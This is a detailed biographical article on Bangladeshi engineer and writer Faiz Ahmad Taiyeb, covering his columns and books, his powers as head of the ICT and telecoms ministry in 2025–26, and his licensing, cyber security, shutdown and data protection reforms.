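# Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb: engineer, writer and head of Bangladesh's ICT and telecoms ministry, 2025–26

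## What did Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb do before he entered government?

Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb (born 1982) is a Bangladeshi telecom engineer and author who ran the country's Ministry of Posts, Telecommunications and Information Technology from 5 March 2025 to 17 February 2026. Before that he worked for telecom companies, most recently in the Netherlands, and wrote books and newspaper columns about Bangladesh's economy, its energy supply and its government's handling of technology.

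Sheikh Hasina and her party, the Awami League, ruled Bangladesh from 2009 until mass protests removed them from power on 5 August 2024. *Networks of Control* (Turner-Rahman, 2025) describes how censorship, surveillance and repressive laws grew under them alongside the country's digital networks, and *Bangladesh on the brink-and beyond* (Sattar and Yousuf, 2025) lists a failing economy among the causes of their fall. An unelected interim government then ran the country until February 2026 under Muhammad Yunus, the economist who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on microcredit. Yunus held the title of Chief Adviser, comparable to prime minister, and Taiyeb ran the telecoms and IT ministry as his special assistant, with the rank of a state minister (UNB, *Two more special assistants to Chief Adviser appointed*).

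### An engineer in telecoms

Taiyeb graduated from the Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology (BUET) in 2005, having studied electrical and electronic engineering, and took an MBA at the University of Dhaka in 2007. Hasan's March 2025 Daily Star interview, *Ensuring data interoperability a top priority*, lists three of Taiyeb's employers: Ericsson, the Swedish maker of network equipment; MTN, a South African mobile operator; and VodafoneZiggo, which sells mobile, broadband and television services in the Netherlands. Hasan doesn't give dates or duties for these jobs, or the countries where Taiyeb worked for Ericsson and MTN, so the order of his early career is unclear.

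Taiyeb's last employer before he entered government was VodafoneZiggo. Digibangla Tech's *Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb Appointed as Special Assistant to Chief Adviser* (2025) gives his post there as "Senior Software Solution Architect", while another biographical account gives it as "lead technology architect". These may be two names for one job, or two jobs at different levels. "Lead" would normally mean some responsibility for other architects' work, which the longer title does not imply.

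Either way, the work is more design than programming. A telecom operator runs many separate programs for keeping customer records, taking orders, activating services on the network and turning usage into bills. When a broadband customer adds a mobile plan, these programs have to match the order to the right customer, activate the SIM card and show the discount for taking both services on the next bill. A solution architect decides which program holds the authoritative copy of each fact, what messages pass between the programs and in what order, and what happens if the process fails halfway and, for example, leaves the customer with a working SIM but no bill. Developers then write the code to that design.

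Much of the difficulty lies in existing systems. VodafoneZiggo's *Surbhi Singh*, a profile of one of the company's application developers, describes a project to replace an old application with cloud-based microservices, which are small programs that each do one job and exchange data through fixed interfaces. Taiyeb's own projects may have been different, but he worked in this kind of environment. Government departments have a similar problem, since each tends to buy its own software and keep its own records. When he took over the ministry, he told Hasan that getting departments' systems to exchange data was his "foremost responsibility".

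### Books and columns

He wrote throughout this period, first for a Bengali audience on the blogging site Somewhere in Blog and later in the newspapers Prothom Alo, The Daily Star and The Business Standard. Digibangla Tech describes him as a writer on sustainable development whose subjects included the management of state assets, design flaws in engineering projects, infrastructure reform and automation.

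Taiyeb published nine books between 2020 and 2025, all but one with Bengali titles. The largest group, on Bangladesh's economic record and how to judge it, consists of *Bangladesh: 50 Years of Economy* (2021), *Incredible Narratives of Overwhelming Development* (2022), *Some Crises and Possibilities of Bangladesh in the Development Question* (2022) and *Principles and Philosophy of Development* (2024). The Bengali word translated as "overwhelming" also means "unstoppable", and that title reads like a joke about official boasting. He wrote about technology and work in his first book, *Fourth Industrial Revolution and Bangladesh* (2020), named after a popular term for the spread of AI, robotics and connected machines through industry, and again in *Microcredit, Education, Unemployment and BCS* (2024), where BCS is the Bangladesh Civil Service. Another book covered water, the environment and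 waste (2022). *Bangladesh Development Trajectory and Democracy Deficit* (2024), the one with an English title, discussed economic development alongside the lack of democracy. *Friendly Nation* came out in 2025, when he was already working for the interim government.

The columns cover similar ground in more detail. The Daily Star's author page, *Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb*, lists 22 of them from July 2022 to October 2024. Seven are about banks, debt, inflation and laundered money. Five are about energy, including one on how to handle the $800 million that India's Adani Group was demanding from Bangladesh and one defending two officials punished over a power-sector report he thought was accurate. Another five deal with data, software and surveillance. He also wrote about pensions, domestic workers and the reliability of official unemployment figures, which he thought were often inconsistent with other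 data. Three weeks after Hasina's fall, he wrote about constitutional reform.

Of these columns, The Daily Star's *The underprivileged worker is not a machine* deals most fully with automation and labour. It appeared in November 2023, when garment workers were striking for higher pay and factory owners said that low productivity justified low wages. Taiyeb accepted the Asian Productivity Organization's figures, which showed that a Bangladeshi garment worker produced $3.4 of value an hour, against $4.1 in Myanmar, $7.5 in India and over $11 in China, but he disputed whose fault this was. He presented automation less as a threat to jobs than as an investment that owners wasted. Machines already did much of the work, he argued, but owners would not pay to train the people who used them, and there were no centres to teach industrial skills to two million workers. Factories took on more untrained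 helpers instead.

He also tried to show that the workers were a bargain at a wage of $140 with overtime, calculating that someone working 14 to 15 hours a day produced at least $1,400 a month. At $3.4 an hour, producing $1,400 takes about 410 hours, or 28 days of that length, so his example assumes almost no days off.

His sums for a pay rise are less sound. He put labour at no more than 10 to 13 percent of a factory's costs and cited a promise by an American clothing trade association to cover a cost increase of five to six percent. That would roughly cover the rise then on offer, from a base wage of $72–75 a month to $100–105, which would add between three and six percent to costs. But Taiyeb argued for a minimum of Tk 20,000, about $180 at the exchange rate he used, and ended by saying that owners should accept the workers' demand, which was higher still. If all wages rose in proportion,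 Tk 20,000 would add 14 percent or more to costs. He pointed out that export prices had gone up and that a weaker taka had raised owners' income in local currency, but he did not work out whether those gains would cover the difference.

He had written about AI earlier that year, two months after ChatGPT's release. In *What threats does ChatGPT pose to academia?*, published in The Daily Star, he worried that students would hand in work they did not understand, that researchers would use the tool to fabricate data, and that its answers would reflect biases in its training text. He wanted the University Grants Commission, which oversees the country's universities, to make plagiarism software compulsory. He also wanted students to defend their assignments and theses in ways that tested their understanding. The second proposal is much better, because plagiarism software looks for matches with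 existing text and a chatbot can produce an essay without any.

He compared Bangladesh's 11,477 papers in the Scopus database in 2021 with India's 222,849 to show how weak Bangladeshi research already was. The raw totals differ by nineteen to one, but India has around eight times as many people, so the gap per head is closer to two to one. He also wrongly called ChatGPT "open source". He disclosed in a note at the end that he had used ChatGPT to prepare the piece.

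*Unravelling the insecurity in our IT infrastructure*, published in The Daily Star in July 2023, is closer to his own trade. Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security firm Bitcrack, had found that the government's birth and death registration site was exposing the names, addresses, dates of birth and national ID numbers of a suspected 50 million people. Nobody had to break in to see the data, which appeared as the second result of a Google search for a database error. Markopoulos wrote to the government's computer incident team and got no reply. Taiyeb noted that the team's website showed pictures of the prime minister and the head of the telecom regulator, BTRC, as the people in charge.

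When he looked for the reasons, managers of government apps told him that the software for birth registration, tax and passports was out of date and that departments budgeted too little to upgrade it. He blamed the way the state bought its websites. Departments had novices build them cheaply, often by copying an existing site, and seldom audited them. No security policy applied across government.

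The exposed records are solid evidence. The managers' testimony is hard to check because they are anonymous, but it explains more than the other incidents he listed, which ranged from a $5 million ransom demand against the national airline to the theft of central bank reserves in 2016. He also thought it unacceptable that a government site published the architecture of national systems, including how their databases and interfaces fit together. That complaint is doubtful, because security engineers generally aim for systems that stay safe when an attacker knows the design, and departments that want to connect their software need to know how the other side works. He also named sites with inadequate encryption, including those of BTRC and the Posts and Telecommunications Division, which he was running less than two years later.

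He distrusted the state's motives as well as its competence with data. In *The expanding horizon of thought policing*, published in The Daily Star in February 2023, he used George Orwell's *1984* to write about surveillance and the manipulation of information by government agencies. The following month he criticised a draft data protection act for its vague wording, its weak protection of sensitive data and the control it gave the state.

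### The case for an interim government

*Bangladeshis Look to the US for Restoration of Democracy*, published in The Diplomat in November 2023, combined these themes and was his most direct piece on who should govern. A general election was due on 7 January 2024, and the main opposition, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), wanted the Awami League to step aside and let a neutral caretaker government run it. Hasina had refused, and almost all of the BNP's senior leaders were in custody.

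Taiyeb argued that no election under Hasina could be fair. After 15 years of partisan appointments, he said, the Election Commission, the police and the courts worked as extensions of the ruling party. The people in these posts also profited from the existing order and would lose from a change of government, so a fair vote was impossible "even if the prime minister wants it". Past elections recognised as fair had taken place under interim governments, so he concluded that Bangladesh needed another interim government, without Hasina.

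The point about incentives is the strongest, because it does not depend on guessing Hasina's intentions. It also creates a problem for his own remedy, since an interim government would inherit the same police officers, judges and officials, and he did not explain how it would hold an honest election with them. Interim governments had managed this before, which is a partial answer. But by his own account, the caretaker government in office at the start of 2007 favoured the BNP and stood aside only after a settlement brokered with American help.

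In the rest of the article, he considered what the United States could do. In December 2021, Washington had imposed sanctions on several officials of the Rapid Action Battalion (RAB), a security force with a record of grave human rights abuses. He credited the sanctions with a large fall in killings and enforced disappearances. In May 2023, the US announced visa restrictions on anyone who undermined the election. He expected these to fall short because, if the government removed a few officials to satisfy Washington, plenty of other loyalists could rig the vote in their place.

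But RAB had other officers too, so if a supply of replaceable loyalists is enough to defeat a visa ban, it should also have defeated the sanctions. His argument about incentives can reconcile the two judgements. A government can rein in a violent police unit and stay in power, but an honest election might remove it, so it had far more to lose by giving way in the second case. Taiyeb did not draw this distinction, and without it his reason for doubting the visa policy would apply equally to the sanctions.

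His evidence that the sanctions worked is also thin. He cited Asian Human Rights Commission figures of 623 enforced disappearances and at least 2,658 extrajudicial killings between 2009 and June 2022. These totals combine the periods before and after the sanctions, so they cannot show a decline. He also credited the sanctions with a "notable improvement in democratic rights", which is hard to reconcile with the arrests and constrained press he described in the same article.

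Taiyeb cited data policy as an example of Hasina's resistance to foreign pressure. She had refused to sign two military agreements with the US, one on mutual supplies and the other on protecting shared secrets. She had also kept the government's policy of data localisation, which required companies to store certain data inside the country. Taiyeb did not explain what was wrong with the policy, but Transparency International Bangladesh's *The Illusion of Personal Data Protection* had argued earlier that year that localisation could put off foreign investors and would give the government the final say over surveillance of the data. That criticism later became relevant to his own record, because a personal data ordinance from his time in office required government approval before sensitive data could go abroad, as Prothom Alo reported in *Personal data protection ordinance*.

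He also complained of repressive provisions in the Digital Security Act, a 2018 law that made many kinds of online speech a crime, and in the "Data Protection Act". Parliament had replaced the Digital Security Act two months earlier and the data protection law was still a draft, but his substantive complaint about both still held. The replacement, the Cyber Security Act, kept many of the same offences. The cabinet approved the data protection draft only on 27 November 2023, according to Transparency International Bangladesh's *Personal Data Protection Act, 2024 (draft)* (2024), which judged the text better than earlier versions but "still a tool for control and surveillance".

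He was not sure of Washington's motives either. He ends the article by asking why the US was holding back economic measures, and whether it wanted democracy in Bangladesh or was using the threat of pressure to win concessions from Hasina. His examples of her defiance fit both readings. The military agreements would have been concessions to the US, dropping the speech offences would have benefited Bangladeshis, and ending data localisation could have served both foreign companies and civil liberties.

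The election went ahead in January 2024 with Hasina still in office. Seven months later, an uprising in Bangladesh, rather than American pressure, brought about the interim government without her that Taiyeb had called for. He was working for it before the end of the year.

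## What was his job in government, and what powers did it carry?

Taiyeb held two posts in the interim government. He advised the ICT Division, the half of the ministry that deals with computing, from late 2024, and took charge of the whole ministry in March 2025. He stayed until the interim government left office in February 2026, though some accounts wrongly date his time in government to 2024–25.

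### From adviser to head of the ministry

His first title was "Policy Adviser (Reform and Coordination)", according to Views Bangladesh's *Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb leaves country* (2026). Hasan and Prothom Alo's *Reports of leaving country, Faiz says, 'I had already taken leave'* date the appointment to November 2024, but another biographical account gives 4 September. November looks right, because Taiyeb told Hasan in the first week of March 2025 that he had worked in ICT for the past three months, and a September start would have made it six.

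Taiyeb's job as an adviser was to recommend, while Nahid Islam made the decisions. Islam, a leader of the protests against Hasina, held the ministry as a full member of the council of advisers, the interim government's cabinet. Taiyeb still seems to have had some influence. He told Hasan that "we" had paused or suspended several unnecessary and questionable ICT projects in those months, though he did not name them.

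Nahid resigned on 25 February 2025 and became head of a new party, the National Citizen Party. Yunus took over responsibility for the ministry and delegated it to Taiyeb on 5 March, DigiBanglaTech reported. The official notice made Taiyeb a special assistant with the pay and privileges of a state minister, a rank below full minister. The title and rank are a poor guide to the job, since Yunus also had a special assistant for defence who ranked with the full advisers. More importantly, the notice gave Taiyeb "executive power", according to BSS's *CA appoints two new special assistants with state minister status* (2025).

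### What executive authority meant

The government's procedural rulebook did not originally provide for special assistants to run ministries. In the July 2012 text of the Cabinet Division's *Rules of Business 1996*, Rule 3B let the prime minister appoint any number of advisers and special assistants, assign them subjects to advise on or special tasks to carry out, and dismiss them at any time.

In November 2024, Yunus used a clause the government had added, 3B(iia), to give three special assistants executive power over home affairs, health and education, according to Daily Observer's *CA appoints three special assistants to aid home, health, education advisers* (2024). Taiyeb's authority almost certainly came from the same clause. Yunus appointed him in March 2025 alongside Sheikh Moinuddin, who took roads and bridges on the same terms. When Moinuddin also received the railways that July,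 the order followed the March precedent and cited this clause, according to BSS's *Sheik Moinuddin gets additional charge of railways ministry* (2025).

Under Rule 4, the minister in charge settles a ministry's business or directs how others settle it. An ordinary state minister may settle only the kinds of case that the prime minister, or the minister with the prime minister's approval, has assigned to him. Taiyeb had more power than his rank suggested, because his authority covered the whole ministry. He could decide files that civil servants sent up, whereas a policy adviser could only have attached an opinion.

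Officially, special assistants used their power "to assist advisers". Moinuddin, another special assistant, worked under an adviser, Muhammad Fouzul Kabir Khan. banglanews24's *Moinuddin, Taiyeb appointed as Special Assistants to CA* (2025) reported that both ministries remained under their respective advisers, but named only Moinuddin's. After Nahid's resignation, there was no adviser between Taiyeb and Yunus. The rulebook leads to the same result, because a ministry without an assigned minister stays in the prime minister's direct charge.

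Applying a prime minister's powers to Yunus requires a small legal inference. The 1996 rules originally required officials to read "prime minister" as "chief adviser" whenever a neutral caretaker government held office, according to Banglapedia's *Rules of Business*. Parliament abolished caretaker governments in 2011, and the 2024 government arose from an uprising. Officials nevertheless treated Yunus as holding the same powers. The 10 November entry in Bangladesh Government Press' *Extraordinary Gazette of November 2024* (2024) records the Chief Adviser appointing special assistants, which the rules allow a prime minister to do.

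Yunus kept overall charge of the ministry and could call for any of its files or dismiss Taiyeb at any time. The cabinet had to approve important policy decisions and every ordinance, a law the president issues when parliament is not sitting. Taiyeb's ministry could draft a data protection law, for example, but it had to consult the government's legislative drafters and then get the text through the council of advisers. He also had to consult the Finance Division before changing a tax or fee, or spending money outside the approved budget. Taiyeb was therefore largely responsible for what his ministry proposed, but he shared responsibility for what became law.

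A full adviser was the interim government's equivalent of a minister, took an oath and belonged to the council that made these decisions. Prothom Alo's *Sheikh Moinuddin, Faiz Taiyeb Ahmad made special assistants to CA Dr Yunus* mentions the swearing-in of a new education adviser on the day of Taiyeb's appointment, but no oath for the two special assistants.

Lawyers had argued over this difference under the caretaker government of 2007–08, which also used special assistants with the rank of state minister. Harun ur Rashid, a barrister and former ambassador, set out the dispute in *Legal position of special assistants to the chief adviser*, published in The Daily Star. Defenders of the practice said the constitution did not forbid it and the special assistants worked under the chief adviser, who answered for them. Critics replied that only the president could appoint state ministers, on a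 prime minister's advice, and that people who had taken no oath of impartiality or secrecy should not be running ministries. Rashid thought only the Supreme Court could settle the matter.

Clause 3B(iia) partly meets the objection by giving special assistants a written basis for executive power, which the 2012 rules lacked. But it does not provide for an oath, and if the critics read the constitution correctly, a rulebook cannot override it. The defence is a little stronger for Taiyeb than for Moinuddin, because Yunus was directly responsible for Taiyeb's ministry.

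An elected minister has to account for the ministry's work in parliament. Bangladesh had no sitting parliament while Taiyeb was in office, so no member could question him or vote down his budget. Journalists, courts and the Anti-Corruption Commission (ACC) could still examine what he did, but only Yunus could readily remove him.

### Two divisions and a first priority

Hasina's government created the ministry in 2014 by merging two older ones, which are now its divisions. The Posts and Telecommunications Division is responsible for the postal service, the telecom regulator BTRC and the state's telecom companies, including the landline and internet provider BTCL and the mobile operator Teletalk. The ICT Division handles government computing projects, cybersecurity, technology parks, training and support for startups.

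Each division's most senior civil servant, its secretary, heads its administration and answers for its spending. Taiyeb relied on these officials to carry out his orders. At his first meeting with the ICT Division after his promotion, he urged officials to find and fix problems in their own organisations without waiting for instructions, according to DigiBanglaTech's *Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb Holds Discussion with ICT Officials in First Meeting* (2025). He also told them that the public had a poor opinion of ICT and that changing that opinion was their job.

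His first priority was data interoperability, the exchange of data between departments. He told Hasan that Yunus had given him a clear directive on it and that he would approach every ministry. If it worked, an office that needed a citizen's date of birth could get it from the birth register instead of asking for another paper certificate.

This was also the aim he had the least authority to achieve on his own. Birth registration belongs to the local government ministry, tax records to the finance ministry and national ID cards to the Election Commission. Under the rulebook, when a matter concerns several ministries, each has to record its views before any order goes out, and disputes they cannot resolve go to the prime minister. Taiyeb could make his two divisions share data, but he had to persuade everyone else or ask Yunus to overrule them.

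He had more direct control over his other aims. He called digitisation the postal service's biggest challenge, and he wanted to end monopolistic control of the fibre network to make data cheaper. He also planned to examine corruption under Hasina. A committee of ICT experts, lawyers and journalists had begun background work for a white paper on ICT, and he intended to discuss a second committee to investigate BTRC and the Posts and Telecommunications Division. He promised only to discuss whether to hold an inquiry into alleged mismanagement of the social obligation fund, which telecom operators pay into to extend service to neglected areas. He offered the ACC's investigators his "highest level of support". Four months later, critics accused him of trying to influence one of their inquiries, in the dispute over a BTCL project.

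### The ministry and the regulator

BTRC issues telecom licences and enforces the rules for operators. Hasan reported that a 2010 amendment to the telecom act took away much of BTRC's authority by requiring it to get the ministry's approval before making any key decision. The ministry's secretary also sat on the boards of several state telecom companies that BTRC was supposed to regulate.

If one of those companies broke its licence terms, BTRC would need the ministry's approval for any serious action, and the ministry's top official would be a director of that company. Private operators competing with it would have good reason to doubt that the rules applied equally. According to Hasan, BTRC had been unable to act against the state companies.

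When Hasan asked about restoring the regulator's independence, Taiyeb said he wanted a capable and independent commission but that independence required accountability. Under the previous government, he said, BTRC's chairman, vice-chairman and commissioners had held excessive power, broken regulations without oversight, and issued many directives that unfairly benefited particular businesses. He said a good number of these directives were still unreviewed, and that corrupt officials could do the same again if BTRC became fully independent without oversight.

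The danger is real, but his account of the past is hard to reconcile with the 2010 amendment. If the ministry had to approve BTRC's key decisions, it either approved the directives that favoured those businesses or failed to catch them. Neither possibility supports ministry control as the remedy. A regulator can be held accountable in other ways, for example by publishing its reasons, opening its accounts to auditors and defending its decisions in court.

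Taiyeb promised to try to balance power between the ministry and the regulator. He suggested a public hearing at which civil society, the judiciary, political parties and businesses could say how BTRC should answer for its decisions, and said he would reduce the secretary's authority if the hearing recommended it. But he said only that a hearing "may" take place, and he did not commit to repealing the amendment or removing the secretary from the company boards. Because he headed the ministry, such changes would also have reduced his own power.

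### Departure and successors

Bangladesh voted on 12 February 2026, and the BNP won 209 seats, enough to govern alone. On the morning of 14 February, Taiyeb flew to the Netherlands via Dubai. That evening, several news outlets reported that he had left after the Chief Adviser summoned him.

When Prothom Alo reached him on WhatsApp that night, he cut off the call, then wrote that he had taken leave from the office on 9 and 10 February and that the ministry had formally said goodbye to him. He did not answer when asked whether he had left the country. According to DigiBanglaTech's *Taiyeb Takes Leave, Returns to Netherlands After Interim Tenure* (2026), the two divisions held their farewells on those dates, he took leave of Yunus on election day, and he had already handed in his official passport.

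These details suggest his departure was planned. According to Views Bangladesh, he did not at first have a copy at the airport of the government order that officials need for foreign travel, but he showed immigration police an electronic one, and there was no travel ban on him. Yunus could still have summoned him after the farewells, and Taiyeb's reply to Prothom Alo did not mention the subject. But the reports of a summons, as Prothom Alo relayed them, gave no reason for it, so they are weak evidence that he was fleeing anything in particular.

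He told DigiBanglaTech that he had done his best in a short time at tasks that needed five years, and that he had not taken "a single taka" corruptly. He blamed mobile business groups and "telecom mafias" for campaigning against him. He planned to look for a job and return to normal life.

He also left two letters for the incoming minister, Fakir Mahbub Anam. Rabbi describes them in *Note left by the former special assistant sets out recommendations for new ICT minister* as both a handover and a warning against losing continuity, with several initiatives still incomplete. Taiyeb asked Anam to keep extending broadband to rural areas and to monitor the results better. He wanted clear and predictable policy on licences and on spectrum, the radio frequencies that mobile networks use, because investors depended on it. He recommended performance reviews for the state telecom companies and a review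 of how the ministry's agencies were organised, since some duplicated each other's work. After a year in charge, he still saw a coordination problem inside his own ministry, separate from the larger one of connecting it to the rest of government.

Anam took over on 17 February as a full minister under the new prime minister, Tarique Rahman. A week later, Rahman assigned the same ministry, along with science and technology, to Rehan Asif Asad, an adviser with the rank of state minister. Asad is closer to Taiyeb in rank, but his post has a different legal basis. BSS's *Gazette on distribution of advisers' responsibilities published* (2026) cites Rule 3B(ii), the clause for advice and assistance, whereas appointments like Taiyeb's used Rule 3B(iia). On that reading, Anam took over Taiyeb's executive power and Asad's role is to advise.

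## What did he change in telecoms and digital law, and what was disputed?

On 15 February 2026, the day after he flew out of Dhaka, Taiyeb posted a list of 13 measures from his time in charge: seven in ICT, five in telecoms and one in posts. DigiBanglaTech's *Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb Highlights ICT, Telecom, and Postal Reforms During Interim Tenure* (2026) presents all 13 as issued and completed, but only six had appeared in the official gazette, according to the statuses Taiyeb gave.

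| Status Taiyeb gave | Measures |
|---|---|
| Gazetted | Cyber Security Ordinance 2025; Personal Data Protection Ordinance 2025 and its 2026 amendment; National Data Management Ordinance 2025; Telecommunication Licensing and Networking Policy 2025; Telecommunications (Amendment) Ordinance 2026 |
| Approved | National Source Code Policy 2026 (by an inter-ministerial meeting); new guidelines for network licences 2026; rollout obligations and performance benchmarks for operators 2025 |
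| Draft published | National AI Policy 2026; National Cloud Policy 2026 |
| Committee's final report | National Surveillance Process Proposal 2026 |
| None stated | Postal Services Ordinance 2026, a reform of an 1898 law |

An ordinance lapses unless parliament approves it within 30 days of its first sitting. The interim government had issued 133 ordinances, and at least 20 lost force in April 2026, including ones on enforced disappearances, corruption and police reform, according to News On AIR's *Bangladesh* (2026).

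Taiyeb's digital laws did better. DigiBanglaTech's *Telecom Amendment Bill 2026 Passed by Voice Vote* (2026) reported that parliament passed the telecom bill on 9 April with no member opposing it. Parliament passed the cyber security bill the next day. BSS lists the personal data bill among those passed. In DigiBanglaTech's *Cyber Security Statute Strengthened* (2026), Taiyeb counted six ordinances that parliament had adopted, four of them as laws. The six were the five gazetted ordinances on his list and an amendment to the cyber security ordinance. He did not mention the postal ordinance.

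Members passed some of the bills within minutes, according to Reform Tracker's *91 bills passed replacing 117 Yunus-era ordinances*. The votes are therefore weak evidence of what members thought of the contents.

### Fewer licences, fewer middlemen

The licensing policy replaced a 2010 policy that split telecom traffic among many kinds of company. An international call, for example, passed through a gateway company and then an exchange company before reaching the customer's mobile operator, and each took a share. Taiyeb told an industry roundtable that the government would discontinue licences issued merely for toll collection, UNB reported in *New policy to end 15 years of telecom irregularities*.

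The council of advisers approved the new policy on 4 September 2025, and the ministry gazetted it on 22 September. It abolished the separate licences for international call gateways, international internet gateways and the exchanges that link operators, and merged the licences for fibre transmission and shared towers. DigiBanglaTech's *Telecom Transformation* (2025) describes the three tiers that remain: access networks, national infrastructure and international connectivity. BTRC's guidelines divide the access tier into mobile and fixed services, so 26 licence types become four, with satellite services in a separate category.

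Taiyeb mainly argued that the intermediaries raised costs and weakened competition. The government also said that the old system had failed to extend the network and that only 22 percent of mobile towers had a fibre connection (BSS, 2025). That figure is good evidence of a poor network, but it doesn't show how much of the problem licensing caused.

Many businesses objected to the process as well as the policy. Dhaka Courier reported that entrepreneurs were angry that the ministry had finalised the draft without consulting them, and that the BNP wanted the government to withdraw it. The mobile operators' association was alarmed by the draft's limits on investment; the gazetted version capped foreign ownership of mobile operators at 85 percent. Two large operators, Grameenphone and Banglalink, welcomed the approved policy, but a third, Robi, was disappointed that the government had not adopted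 the industry's suggestions, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Bangladesh Approves Telecom Networking Licence Policy 2025 to Drive Competition*. Internet providers protested again in October, when BTRC published draft guidelines for fixed services.

The government promised that internet prices would not rise, but it was still consulting on fees and revenue sharing, so the promise was hard to rely on.

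Taiyeb's language was also more drastic than the plan. He called the old regime "mafia-like" and announced a review of more than 3,000 licences, legal and illegal, from Hasina's time. BTRC's chairman, Emdad ul Bari, had told the roundtable that cancelling licences was not under consideration. The policy ends the old types of licence, but existing companies have until at least 30 June 2027 to move to the new categories.

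Once in power, the BNP revised the policy it had wanted withdrawn. DigiBanglaTech's *Govt Finalizes Major Telecom Licensing Reform to Expand Broadband Nationwide* (2026) describes a draft that BTRC sent to the ministry on 24 May 2026. The draft keeps the policy's broad structure but divides fixed services into nationwide and district internet providers, lowers the foreign ownership limit for mobile operators to 80 percent and raises fees for infrastructure companies. Smaller providers could become more dependent on the nationwide ones, even though the reform was meant to remove intermediaries.

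### Starlink and the claim that he issued no licences

Taiyeb claimed to be the first minister in Bangladesh's history to have issued no telecom licences, "leaving no scope for corruption". The New Nation, in *License denial angers many*, took this to mean that he had refused to grant new licences.

Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, got its licence while Taiyeb ran the ministry. Yunus had discussed the service with Musk in February 2025, and on 25 March he told officials to launch it within 90 days. Starlink applied to the regulator, BTRC, on 7 April. BTRC decided in principle to license it on 21 April, and Yunus approved the licence on 28 April. Taiyeb announced the launch on 20 May, with packages at Tk 4,200 and Tk 6,000 a month and a one-time equipment cost of Tk 47,000. He admitted the service was expensive and presented it as an alternative for premium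 customers and a way to reach areas without fibre.

His claim is therefore true only in the narrow sense that he did not issue the licence himself. BTRC issued it, and Yunus gave the final approval. The government did issue a licence in Taiyeb's time, so licensing had not stopped. He may have meant that he had turned away domestic applicants, which would fit his remark that many people were unhappy, but he named no applicants and said the full story could wait.

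### Shutdowns and surveillance

In March 2025, The Daily Star reported that new guidelines for satellite internet would let the government shut it down. Satellite service might otherwise have offered a way around an internet shutdown like the one Hasina's government imposed during the 2024 protests. Taiyeb denied the report on Facebook. The newspaper then cited provisions that made a shutdown possible through the local gateways that connect the service to Bangladesh's internet.

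The Daily Star had the stronger argument in this exchange. By 7 April, Taiyeb was promising to amend the law so that no government could legally shut down the internet, which would have been unnecessary if the rules already prevented shutdowns.

He kept that promise, at least on paper. Section 97 of the telecommunications amendment bans shutdowns of internet or telecom services under any circumstances, according to Bonik Barta's *Govt approves telecommunication amendment ordinance*. The council of advisers approved the text in December 2025, and the president issued the ordinance in early February 2026, days before the election.

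Taiyeb said the change withdrew the state's legal authority to shut down the internet. The Daily Star's *The draft Telecommunication Ordinance 2025* argues that no explicit authority had existed. Officials at the National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre (NTMC), the state's surveillance agency, had given operators unpublished orders, either orally or in encrypted messages. A government willing to issue orders this way could also ignore a ban, but the new section would still help an operator that wanted to refuse an order or a customer who went to court.

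The amendment also reversed much of the ministry's control over BTRC by returning most licensing decisions to the regulator. It kept ministerial approval only for certain national licences, after an independent study. BTRC must hold a public hearing every four months and publish what it does afterwards. This went further than Taiyeb's statement, when he took office, that a hearing "may" take place.

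The surveillance provisions are more doubtful. The amendment abolished NTMC and created a Centre for Information Support under the home ministry. Bonik Barta reported that the centre would give technical help with lawful interception but not conduct surveillance itself. Taiyeb said in DigiBanglaTech's *Telecom Reform Reshapes Regulation* (2026) that the law required prior approval, later review, time limits and logs of who had used the system.

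The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a group of companies, academics, investors and civil society organisations, gave credit for the shutdown ban in its *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh*, but objected that the new centre has broad surveillance powers. GNI relied on press reports because the final text was not yet public, so it may have misjudged the details. Its objection to the supervision is harder to answer, because the council that hears complaints is chaired by the home secretary, the top civil servant in the ministry that houses the centre. Parliament's telecom committee is also supposed to publish an annual report on interception, which would be a more independent check if members got the information they needed.

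According to Taiyeb, the law parliament passed gave agencies wider access than his ordinance had. No one amended the bill on the floor, so the change must have been in the text the new government introduced.

The amendment also extended BTRC's reach. Services such as Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp now have to follow its guidelines, and the legal definition of telecommunication services includes AI. In *Telecom Transformation Through New Regulatory Ordinance* (2026), DigiBanglaTech expects this to give the regulator a larger role in filtering online content. The state may therefore still be able to control what people see online, even though it can't shut down the internet.

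### Speech offences and personal data

Taiyeb began work on the cyber security ordinance in January 2025, when he was still an adviser. The final version dropped nine sections of Hasina's cyber law that officials had used to harass and arrest people, including those on online defamation and propaganda against the 1971 liberation war. The telecom amendment later limited the speech offence in telecom law to incitement to violence, in line with the ordinance.

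Critics thought the ordinance kept too much of the old system. Global Voices' *Bangladesh interim government's 'right' to uninterrupted internet access is a sham* (2025) objected to the January draft's vague categories of forbidden speech, its broad police powers and a new cyber security agency with authority over online content. The article compared that authority to the provisions BTRC had used in the past to order removals arbitrarily. GNI still had similar objections to the ordinance as issued, including disproportionate access to users' data. Dropping an offence protects people from prosecution for it, but they can still be silenced without a trial by an order to take down a post.

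Of the two data ordinances, the personal data one sets out when anyone may collect and use information about a person, and the data management one covers how government bodies hold and exchange it. Taiyeb said the first made personal data the individual's own asset. People could ask to see what an organisation held on them and sue companies or the government over a breach. No person or company could process their data without consent.

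The government has much more freedom than that suggests. According to GNI, the ordinance lets the government collect data without clear limits for national security, public order, law enforcement and other purposes it defines, and exempts much of public administration from the ordinance's transparency rules. The data management ordinance adds compulsory disclosures. Citizens may legally own their data but still have little control over what the state does with it, which is close to the objection Taiyeb had raised as a columnist.

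A National Data Authority is responsible for supervision, but the government had not yet set it up when parliament passed the laws in April 2026. Taiyeb also wanted the authority to support a single digital identity for each citizen and data exchange between departments, which had been his first priority. These roles are awkward to combine, because linking government records helps public services but also makes misuse more damaging. The authority's independence from the ministries it supervises will matter more than the wording about ownership.

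The interim government softened the personal data ordinance before leaving office. According to DigiBanglaTech's *Bangladesh Enforces Personal Data Protection Ordinance with Local Storage Mandate* (2026), an amendment of 5 February 2026 required critical infrastructure operators that store data in the cloud to keep one synchronised copy in Bangladesh, and applied the same rule to restricted personal data. The amendment also removed prison as a penalty under section 48, leaving only fines.

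Taiyeb later complained that the BNP government had dropped criminal penalties for large-scale data fraud under pressure from the platforms. He may have meant provisions other than section 48, but the move away from criminal penalties had started while he was in office.

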